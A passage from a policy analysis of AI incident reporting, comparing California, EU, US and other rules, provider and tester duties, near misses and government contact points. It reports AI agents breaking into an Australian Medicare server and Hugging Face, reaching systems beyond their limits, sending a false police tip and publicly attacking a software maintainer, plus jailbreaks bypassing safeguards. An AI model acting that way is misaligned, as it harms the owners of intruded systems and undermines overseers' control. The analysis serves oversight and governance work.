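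Officials and signatories met again on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If they work, companies could find intrusions like the Medicare one sooner. But a company could meet all these deadlines without telling anyone what its monitors had found.

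In October, after the Anthropic disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force issued a statement calling notification and repair a critical national security duty, and its head, Jay Clayton, demanded full transparency from Anthropic towards everyone concerned, RMF24 reported. This goes further than either bill because it includes the people affected, but it is a press statement rather than a regulation. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it left open how the government would check compliance.

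The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, in charge of building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of making a model ignore its safeguards). Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If the 120 days run from the first meeting, when the Force adopted its charter, its recommendations are due in mid-February 2027.

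On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company notices it. An event in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting falls outside the definition, and the agencies would treat it as an ordinary cybersecurity matter.

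That distinction helps an engineer looking for the cause, but it matters much less to the operator of the damaged server, who has to replace the same stolen passwords either way. A channel that used the federal definition as its only trigger would leave out victims of hijacked agents.

By November, Force officials were urging federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that fear of regulators would not stop companies from reporting. This comes from Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg's account from an unnamed official. About a month earlier, the Force had warned of the consequences it was now asking agencies to soften. It did not give companies a reporting deadline or a contact on either occasion, and Michael was still working with them on reporting protocols.

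### Would any of these rules have caught the Medicare breach?

The rules can be compared by the date on which each would have required a report if all of them had applied at the time. The deadlines are counted from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had written up the intrusion.

California's law would not have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. New York's similar definition would probably lead to the same result.

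In November an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended cutting the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. This alone would change nothing for Australia, because the deadline doesn't apply to events below the reporting threshold. The panel also called for broader reporting of incidents to government agencies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). For cases like Medicare, broader reporting matters more than a shorter deadline.

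The EU's rules come closer to requiring notification. Under the Code of Practice, a report on a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. OpenAI could have objected that the harms listed in the AI Act fit a quiet intrusion badly, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. The Medicare agent ran on an experimental internal model. But GovAI records that OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face attack. Either OpenAI reads its duty broadly or it thought an attack already in the news was worth reporting anyway.

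Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not have applied to a research model that broke into an Australian server, because the model was not a high-risk system on the European market and the break-in did not happen in a member state. A rule like China's would have required Services Australia to report the break-in, but the agency did not know about it.

The triggers in the two American bills fit this incident better. Moran's list includes gaining unauthorised access to a system, and the agent was answering a research question, not taking a test designed to make it misbehave. If the Commerce Department had designated the model, OpenAI would have had until 19 August to report. Under FRONTIER, the deadline would have been about 15 August if an agent breaking into a stranger's server counts as loss of control. That should count, but the bill needs to say so plainly.

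Even in these favourable cases, the report would have gone to Brussels or Washington. Seven of the rules and bills described here put the reporting duty on developers of AI models or systems: California's, New York's, the two EU articles, the Code, and the two bills. Six of them send the ordinary report only to authorities that supervise the developer. The seventh, Article 73, sends it to authorities where the incident happened, but only within the EU. California's 24-hour rule could bring in a police force elsewhere, but only if someone's life is in danger. None of the seven requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered.

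A report to Washington in mid-August would have helped Australia only if a US official had passed it on, and the bills let the official decide whether to do so.

### What other governments can demand

Most governments have even less to rely on. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, the EU among them, that are home to no developer at the frontier but have to live with the models others build. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some duty to report serious AI incidents. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no such duty of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law. (The study leaves out the United States and China.)

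In their analysis, a reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report in order to work. Only three of the 27 provisions combine a time limit with a consequence, and 19 specify no consequence. Two of the three are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI in the judiciary.

Nine of the 27 fall on the company that provides the AI, and only three of those, all European, are binding and in force. The others usually fall on a bank, an online platform or a public body that uses the technology. South Korea's voluntary financial guidelines, for example, call on financial companies to report immediately any AI incident that could become systemic. Such users can report only what they see, and neither they nor their regulator has access to the developer's logs.

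Many of these duties also use a reporting channel from an older field, such as data protection or financial crime, and keep that field's conditions for when a report is due. Nobody may therefore have to report an AI incident that leaks no personal data, causes no outage and involves no suspicious payment. As far as anyone has found, the Medicare intrusion was such an incident. Existing channels can work if someone adapts them. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told firms to file a report when their suspicions involve generative AI or deepfakes. India has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that must be reported to its cybersecurity agency within six hours.

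Another gap would remain even if every country copied the EU's rules. Under each provision in the study, one organisation reports on what it controls, and no organisation is responsible for combining the reports. If agents from three companies made the same kind of mistake in three countries, each regulator might see only one odd event.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

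Australia is the most likely to require reporting next. It had only non-binding guidance when OpenAI's agent broke in. After an urgent review of the breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider compulsory notification within set time limits, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator. The government has agreed only to consider a notification duty, but a law made by the affected state would at least require developers to notify its own government first. OpenAI also sells its products in Australia, which gives the country some leverage over it.

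### Should reporting be compulsory?

Voluntary reporting relies on the company with the most to lose from disclosure. A developer that reports a break-in invites headlines, lawsuits and questions from customers, while a rival that conceals a similar one avoids them. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the developers' own announcements. If the victim hasn't noticed and no researcher is looking, disclosure depends on the developer's goodwill. A legal deadline would also give employees who want to warn someone a stronger case against colleagues who would rather finish the investigation first.

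Mandatory reporting has not yet been shown to work, though. GovAI also notes that several jurisdictions already had mandatory rules when these incidents happened. California's rules led to no report on the Hugging Face incident because it did not qualify. A law that requires reports but sets the wrong threshold may even make things worse, since a company can then truthfully say it has met all its obligations.

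The main argument for voluntary reporting is that companies will be more candid. A frank report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to read exactly this. If the law requires reports and penalises companies, they have a strong incentive to let their lawyers write them and to include as little as the law allows. India's AI guidelines respond to this concern by proposing a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that deliberately left out penalties.

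Voluntary guidance is also easier to correct than a statute. California wrote its definitions in 2025 with mass-casualty events in mind, and changing them takes a new law. Within three months of the Hugging Face attack, the three federal agencies published a definition that fits the 2026 intrusions. Congress could get some of the same flexibility by letting a regulator add triggers, as the Moran bill does.

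Anthropic's record gives some support to the case for voluntary reporting. The company told the government about the visa applications, although no federal statute on AI incidents required it to. In the Philadelphia case, according to Hoefer, its model sent the false tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew. A 72-hour rule might have saved a few days. But Anthropic was dealing with an American police force and the US State Department while the federal government was watching the industry closely. Its conduct in these cases is a poor guide to how a developer would treat a small foreign agency that had noticed nothing.

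The two sides are partly arguing about different documents. The objection about candour applies to a full account of causes, but much less to a first alert. The alert would give the date of the intrusion, the server and the files taken. The victim could mostly find these facts in its own logs once it knew to look, and they reveal little about what the developer's engineers knew or neglected. A requirement to report them within days, with a penalty for silence, would have got Australia its warning in August. The longer account could follow on terms that make engineers willing to write it honestly.

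## Should compute providers, outside testers and near misses be covered too?

When only developers have to report, the company that holds the evidence also decides whether there is anything to disclose. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". For most types of incident, almost nobody outside the developer can see the early signs, and the developer has the least reason to report them. The people who could judge the damage cannot see what caused it. OpenAI and Services Australia were in roughly this position in the Medicare intrusion.

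A channel depends less on the developer's judgement if other organisations can report too, and if the reporting trigger is less open to interpretation. Those organisations could be compute providers, outside testers and deployers (organisations that use someone else's model in their own products or work).

| Possible reporter | Usually sees | Usually cannot see | Could report first |
|---|---|---|---|
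| Compute provider | Who pays, how much hardware runs and when, where traffic goes, complaints from outside | Prompts, the model's behaviour, the purpose of the work | Attacks from rented machines, odd transfers of data, hijacked accounts |
| Outside tester | How a model behaves in the tests that the developer allows | Most of the developer's internal use | Dangerous behaviour before release, an agent leaving its test environment |
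| Deployer | What the model did in its own product or office, and who suffered | The developer's logs, the same fault elsewhere | Harm to its own customers, staff or systems |

### What a compute provider could notice

Providers know less about their customers than one might expect. In 2021 they told the US Commerce Department that they collect no uniform set of customer data, though they normally require an email address and a means of payment. But because they run the network, they can see how much data leaves a customer's machines and where it goes. They also hear from victims, because the network address in a victim's log often belongs to the provider.

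Some of the more revealing records may also sit on the provider's hardware. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* lists logging and identity management among the services that cloud companies supply, and investigators need both to work out who did what. But a provider is not normally free to read the logs it stores for a customer. It is also hard to infer purpose from traffic alone, since an agent collecting public statistics and an agent stealing files can look much the same from outside.

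A provider is therefore most useful when somebody has already noticed an attack but doesn't know who is behind it. In the Hugging Face case, the company that hosted the agents' outside storage account might have been able to trace it to OpenAI before 20 July. A provider could also notice a thief renting machines with a stolen password, or the theft of a model's weights, which involves moving a very large amount of data. A provider would almost certainly have missed the Medicare intrusion, because the agent retrieved some files from one server and nobody complained.

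### The 2024 rule on foreign customers

The US government has already tried to make compute providers report. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. It would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use. Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and network addresses, as well as the estimated amount of computation and the dates of the training run.

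This was closer to a register of training runs than to an incident channel, because a provider had to report a large model even if nothing had gone wrong. The nearest thing to an incident duty was that a provider with evidence of malicious activity through a foreign reseller of American computing capacity would have had to report it and close the accounts. Because the rule was about foreign customers, it would not have covered OpenAI's training of its own models.

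Critics doubted that it would work even for its own purpose. Some told the department that skilled hackers would get round identity checks, and others that customers would move to providers abroad. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim but called the proposals ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, backed the identity checks but urged the department to delay requiring reports on AI models until allies had agreed to matching rules.

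The department does not seem to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. In November 2026 the same bureau addressed foreign customers again, this time through an export control. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives companies based in China, or in several other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier told cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules.

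The new rule will produce some of the records that a reporting channel needs, although it does not require anyone to report an incident. The bureau expects exporters to obtain evidence of a foreign data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators may also have to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the hardware, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give them that information. A provider trying to trace an agent through a chain of resellers would have the same difficulty.

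### Objections to a provider's duty

Customers give cloud companies their most valuable data on the understanding that the company will not look at it. A duty to search for signs of an incident would break that understanding, and developers could respond by moving abroad or building their own data centres. Providers also worry about losing legal protection. A 2015 US law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only through September 2026, the Atlantic Council reports.

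False alarms would be common. Security firms routinely break into systems with the owners' permission, and a large training run can look like many runaway agents because both keep many machines busy. Officials who received a report of every unusual traffic pattern would soon stop reading the reports.

A provider that reports a customer may lose the account. Some providers also invest in the developers that rent their hardware, so a report could lower the value of their own shares. The 2024 proposal covers such deals but does not address the provider's incentive to stay silent. In one of its examples, an American company that invests in a foreign developer partly through computing credits has to report the developer's training run. Cloud companies are not especially open about their own failures either. The Atlantic Council found that they do not fully disclose flaws in their services when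 customers have nothing to fix. Where a developer owns its data centres, there is no separate provider to report on it.

A narrower duty would meet most of these objections. A provider that receives a credible complaint about a customer's machines would forward it at once to the customer's designated lead and preserve the logs. If the customer did not answer within, say, 24 hours, the provider would tell the authorities. The provider would not have to read any prompts, and a victim's complaint is much better evidence than unusual traffic. The conflict of interest would remain, but the victim would know when it complained and could go to the authorities itself.

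### Testers and deployers

Outside testers, unlike compute providers, can see how a model behaves. But they work on the developer's terms, as METR did when it investigated the July attack. A tester that reports a client against the client's wishes may not get another contract, so it has much the same conflict of interest as a provider that has invested in its customer.

Testers need a right to report directly to the authorities, with a copy to the developer, and protection if the developer objects. The companies that signed the White House Accord could write this right into their outside auditors' contracts now. It would need a limit, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and the government would learn little from a report every time they succeed. It would be sensible to require a report when an agent leaves its test environment or touches someone else's system.

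Deployers see the harm itself, and most of the reporting duties that Schwab and colleagues found already fall on them. But they may be partly to blame, for example if they gave an agent more access than it needed, and so may have their own reason not to report the harm.

Sometimes nobody knows who the deployer is. Gomez and colleagues examined a case in which a software maintainer rejected an AI coding agent's code, and the agent then researched the maintainer and attacked them in public. Neither the agent's operator nor its underlying model is known. A channel that accepts only reports about a named developer could not have taken the maintainer's report. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests that a reporting system may also need to let consumers and companies that build on a model submit reports.

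If more parties report, the recipient may get several messages about the same event and have to match them. This takes extra work, but matching messages is also how OpenAI and Hugging Face finally solved the July case.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Adding more reporters would not settle which events they should report. Several definitions depend on whether an event caused serious harm or plausibly could, and an engineer on call at night may be unable to judge that. Ortega imagines a developer that realises its model will strengthen an attack meant to overwhelm a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If nobody on shift understands water systems, the staff may spend hours deciding whether the attack threatens national security.

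He proposes doing most of this thinking before release. The developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose national security risks in public use. The case would make a broad claim, for instance that the model is not an unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the model cannot help a technically minded person without security training to find and exploit flaws, and test results would support each narrower claim. After release, any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

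Ortega gives the example of an attempted attack on an electricity grid. In its safety case, the developer concedes that the model could help with a cyberattack but claims that its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. It then finds that somebody has used the model to prepare deceptive emails to the grid's employees, presumably to take the grid down. The grid is still running, so a rule that covered only actual harm would not require a report. Ortega treats the event as reportable because the safeguards failed, which weakens the developer's claim.

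Six hours after the discovery, the developer calls the agency's emergency line. It describes the attack, explains how it has cut off the attacker's access, and shares what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans. The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet succeeded, and gives the attacker's network addresses to law enforcement. About 20 days later, it begins an investigation. It obtains the full record of the attacker's exchanges with the model, finds a new way to bypass the safeguards, and orders developers to test for it before releasing more models.

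The process is fast because the hard question was settled in advance. The grid company, which is the victim, also hears on the same day, but only because the agency calls it. Ortega's rules do not require the developer to do so.

They also cover only models that the public can use, which would leave out both the Medicare agent and the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too, and after the incidents of 2026 that extension looks essential. Suppose OpenAI had claimed in writing that agents in training could not reach the open internet or one another. What its staff saw around 26 May would have weakened that claim, and a report would have been due about three weeks before the Medicare intrusion and six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

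The proposal has a serious weakness, which Ortega acknowledges. Developers that make fewer or vaguer claims have less to report, so a careful company with forty precise claims could file many reports while a careless one with three vague claims filed none. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on at least some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would catch more events, but the engineer on call would have to judge whether an event weakens a claim about "unacceptable" risk, which is the kind of judgement the scheme was supposed to spare them. Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. The scheme would work best if the agency wrote a standard list of specific claims that every developer had to defend.

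### When should other countries hear?

Gomez and colleagues instead ask which incidents need an international response. Their framework has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order. The assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the event and whether existing rules exclude the subject, as they may for military use. The assessor then checks the event against a short list of those that call for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer.

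If the event is not on that list, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges the group as a whole. The remaining criteria are the kind of harm that has occurred, its severity on a five-level scale, whether containing it takes more than one country, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has revealed a fault that others may share. The assessment has three possible results: escalate, which means countries coordinate a response; alert, which means they share information or offer help; and discard.

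The team then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking whether each would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to see when the result would change. Five incidents ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard.

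The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played an obvious part. A Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's coding tool for espionage, for example, led to immediate escalation. Harm that builds up over time was harder to assess. Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score only two or three out of five, so the incident qualified only when the assessors counted the images together.

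Even then, the result is less well supported than it appears. The paper reports that this incident passed the severity test, which requires level four, but also that it did not reach level four in any single category of harm on the quantified scale. The escalation seems to rest partly on the assessors' view that the incident ought to qualify.

One of the discarded cases is relevant to who should report. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework discards the case because AI did not cause the attack and was only a possible source of warning. That may be right for a framework about AI incidents, but if the allegation is true, the company alone decided what to do with the evidence it held.

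Ten cases are a small sample, and the same people designed the criteria, chose the cases and scored them. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. They also tested whether the criteria catch known incidents, but not how many trivial ones would also qualify. Still, almost nobody else has tested reporting criteria on real events, and the exercise exposed faults in existing law.

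*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the project, describes three design patterns that cause incidents to be missed. One is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see someone copy its model's weights but will probably never see what the thief does with them. Under most of the triggers in the EU's and California's laws, the developer has nothing to report until the harm has occurred. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

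Another pattern is judging each incident separately, as with the Grok images. The EU's financial rules avoid this by requiring firms to count computer failures with the same root cause together. The summary also criticises thresholds that make sense to a lawyer but nobody can test quickly, such as an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The financial rules instead use measurable conditions, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in at least two member states.

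The full paper adds a fourth pattern, treating a lasting condition as an event. By OpenAI's figures, about 500,000 people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that suggest a mental-health risk such as psychosis or mania. This has no starting point, so it would trigger an alert either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and reporting abnormal changes, much as banks do with fraud losses. That is sensible, but those reports belong in regular statistics, because a duty officer waiting for news of a break-in has no use for them.

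### Near misses

A near miss can show how a system fails before anyone is harmed. An alarm on the Medicare agent's earlier, failed attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare might have stopped the run before the agent reached a server with weaker defences. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was modest, but an attacker with the same tokens could have done far more. The framework assigns this case an alert because other platforms may have the same fault.

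Older industries, including aviation, routinely report near misses. Ortega describes a notice that an American nuclear plant filed in 2024 because a structure meant to limit the release of radiation had been out of order for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. American laboratories must also report when a genetically modified organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill. When Gomez and colleagues assessed AI rules in April 2026, they found no binding framework that required near-miss reports.

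The danger of covering near misses is that there could be too many reports to handle. If one in a million of the old runs that OpenAI searched contained a blocked attempt to enter someone else's system, OpenAI alone would file a thousand reports for every billion runs. Cybersecurity already has this problem. Submissions to the main public catalogue of software flaws rose by 32% in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council, and the US standards agency that maintains the related national database said in early 2025 that its backlog was still growing.

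Cybersecurity also offers a partial remedy. By March 2026 the national database held about 339,000 flaws, but a US government list of flaws that attackers had exploited held only 1,551, fewer than one in 200. A busy administrator can start with the short list. An AI channel could sort its reports in a similar way. Theft of weights, loss of control and entry into an outside system would require an immediate message. Failed attempts would go into a monthly report, grouped by cause, and would require an immediate message only if other companies probably have the same fault.

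Developers would do the grouping, which would bring back some of the discretion that makes developer-only reporting weak. Fixed indicators would limit that discretion, such as an agent using a password nobody had given it or reaching a network it was supposed to be cut off from. An intrusion should never count as a near miss just because the agent seems to have taken nothing, since a developer's first findings can be wrong, as OpenAI's were in the Medicare case.

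## Who should send and receive the notifications?

Once the parties have agreed which events count, someone at the developer has to decide that one has happened, and someone in a government has to read the notification and act on it. These designated leads, the named people or offices responsible for sending and receiving notifications, need written powers as well as a title. OpenAI's plan to specify who decides on notifying affected parties suggests that nobody clearly held that power in the summer of 2026.

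### The lead inside a company

On-call staff, like those who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June, can see what the software did but may not know whose system it touched. The head of the research team can find out, but would lose work if the run stopped. Someone outside that team, who reports to the chief executive or a board committee, should therefore be able to declare an incident without the researchers' permission.

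Any legal deadline should run from the moment anyone at the company learns of the event. If it ran from the lead's declaration, the company could gain time by pressing the lead to wait.

Company lawyers have good reasons to review an alert before it goes out, since it may become evidence in a lawsuit, break a confidentiality agreement or blame the wrong party. But the victim remains exposed during the review. Arms control offers a way to avoid this delay. The United States and Russia exchange messages through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes these messages as in essence preauthorised. The two sides have agreed the formats in advance, so nobody senior has to approve each message.

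A developer's lawyers could likewise approve a form once, with blanks for the time, the system entered, what the agent did there, whether it has stopped, and a telephone number. The lead would fill it in and send it, with a copy to the lawyers, who would still review the longer reports that follow. Some alerts would turn out to be wrong, and a recipient who gets several false alarms will take the next alert less seriously. But waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as the Medicare email showed.

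To keep false alarms down, the lead needs direct access to the logs, including those of internal training runs and tests. Otherwise the lead knows only what the research team chooses to pass on. The lead also needs the power to order staff to preserve records and to wake an engineer who can interpret them. Then, if a victim reported a suspicious account name, the lead could have someone search for it the same night.

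One person cannot do this job, because a week has 168 hours and keeping a single desk always staffed takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. A large developer can afford that, while a small one could use an on-call rota or share a duty desk with other firms, provided that whoever answers is authorised to send the first alert. Every lead needs a deputy with the same powers, because an incident may happen while the lead is on a plane. Compute providers need a similar desk to receive complaints from victims.

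The lead still works for the developer, so staff who think the lead is failing to report an incident need a second route. They could go first to a board member and then, after perhaps a day, to the government contact. The confidential channel in the FRONTIER Act, which would also take reports from the public, could be used for this. Some of these reports will come from people who know only part of what happened. The official who receives one can call the company's lead to ask about it, which is a useful check even when there is an innocent explanation.

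### The contact inside a government

Public health has the most detailed written description of the receiving role. The World Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, which bind all WHO members, require each country to name a national focal point that WHO can reach at all times. WHO's *Designation/establishment of National IHR Focal Points*, a guide for governments, explains that the focal point should be an office, because no individual can be on call every hour of the year. Staff should use a generic institutional email address, not private ones. The health ministry sends the focal point's details to WHO in coordination with the foreign ministry, and the country confirms them by 1 March each year.

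These rules are useful because a list of personal addresses would soon be badly out of date. According to WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*, about 20% of the staff primarily responsible change each year. In 2017 WHO had round-the-clock contact details for 98% of the focal points, but having a number to ring doesn't ensure that someone will answer. Some focal points have told researchers that their offices are not reachable at all times, and many need approval from authorities outside the health sector before they can notify WHO. The guide had advised governments to consider what legal authority the office would need, and to arrange for official clearance within the time limits.

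The regulations also require the focal point to pass information to the parts of government that need it, including border posts, clinics and hospitals. Amendments in 2024 added a separate national authority to coordinate how the country carries out the regulations. The same split makes sense for AI, because the staff who answer the telephone at night need not also persuade forty agencies to keep their contact details current.

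The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires each country to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the other parties which authority and contact point will issue and receive notifications. The contact point must be available continuously, and the country must report any change promptly. The IAEA keeps a list of these contacts and distributes it. It has also brought the listed authorities together every two years since 2001, according to its *Seventh Meeting of the Competent Authorities*. No organisation appears to keep a similar list for AI incidents, so a developer that had to warn twenty governments would first have to find the right contact in each one.

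Part of such a list exists in cybersecurity. Many countries have a national computer emergency response team, which takes reports of attacks, warns the operators at risk and deals with its counterparts abroad. Many of these teams publish a standard description of whom they serve, what authority they have, when staff are on duty, and how to send them an encrypted message. A developer's lead could use that information without a treaty.

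The US State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) is a good model for the desk. The NRRC says its watch officers work in three eight-hour shifts and follow written procedures. The agreement with Moscow requires a Russian speaker on duty at all times. Officers translate each incoming message and send it to the agencies concerned. If it is urgent, they telephone the military and intelligence agencies before the written version is ready. Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, adds that the centre has two back-up sites and reaches Russia by both satellite and undersea cable.

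Those back-ups are worth the money. On 11 September 2001, after the attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link, the United States used the centre to tell Russia that the raised alert level of US forces was "not directed at Russia". Publishing a single contact is a good rule, but there should be several lines for reaching that contact.

An AI desk would need the equivalent of the Russian speaker, an officer who can read a technical message and tell what kind of event it describes. The officer must be able to recognise a break-in even when the message opens by describing a software flaw, as the Medicare email did. The officer must then be free to ring the ministry or operator at risk without asking a superior first. This freedom should extend beyond computer security, because a developer may need to warn a visa office about false applications or a police force about a false report.

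The American centre may soon be written into statute under a House bill, H.R. 8086, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists the duties, which include always having a linguist on duty who can translate technical messages in both Mandarin and Russian, and agreeing with other agencies how to work together. A government that set up an AI contact by ministerial letter could lose it at the next reorganisation, so a short statute like this would be worth copying.

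### When nobody answers

A notification can reach a government without reaching the officials who need it. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but for reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry. When Russia's early warning system detected the launch, President Boris Yeltsin put the country's strategic forces on high alert, and he and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

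Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian risk reduction centre would have got the notice to the right people. This is plausible because the centre is part of the defence ministry. Gottemoeller once ran arms control at the State Department, so she is hardly a neutral judge of the centres, but she and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental escalation.

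The usual problem with hotlines between the United States and China has been that nobody answers. The two countries announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake a year later, President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days.

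The next crisis came in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. Accounts differ, but in all of them the Americans could not get a prompt reply from anyone with authority. Freeman and McFarland write that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* says the silence lasted 24 hours and that the presidential hotline was not used. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that calls on the hotline went unanswered. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, an analyst recalls that President George W. Bush tried twelve times to get through to Jiang.

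The two defence ministries agreed on their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Karson and Koh write that a call on it needs 48 hours' notice, but according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), the side receiving a request has 48 hours or more to respond, though nothing prevents the two from talking immediately. With a 48-hour wait, officials who requested a call when agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July would have talked on 13 July, the last day of the attack.

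The link has worked at least once when it mattered. In autumn 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not going to manufacture a crisis before the election. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. His ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

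Part of the problem is that the officials who answer the phone have no authority to respond. Freeman and McFarland write that lower-level Chinese officials could face accusations of foreign influence if they dealt directly with another government, so everyone waits for the top leadership to agree on a response, which may take days. A designated lead with standing permission to receive messages would help.

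Defining a contact's duties would not help when the leadership prefers silence. Many Chinese officials and strategists think hotlines encourage American risk-taking, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed, and some see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage. This reluctance is a reason to reserve an AI contact for technical messages about accidents, which a government can accept without conceding anything.

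Freeman and McFarland pass on a suggestion from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl that might make such messages easier to accept. A text line could let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying, so a junior official could confirm that it had arrived without committing the government to anything. The health regulations already separate acknowledging from replying. When WHO asks a country to verify a report, the country has 24 hours to send at least an acknowledgement. Recipients on an AI channel could be asked to acknowledge messages within an hour, and a sender who heard nothing would go to the next contact on the list.

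Contacts between friendly governments and companies can fail for reasons unrelated to politics. The Medicare mailbox failed because staff opened it only once a day. Such failures are much easier to find in advance than political ones.

### What a test message can prove

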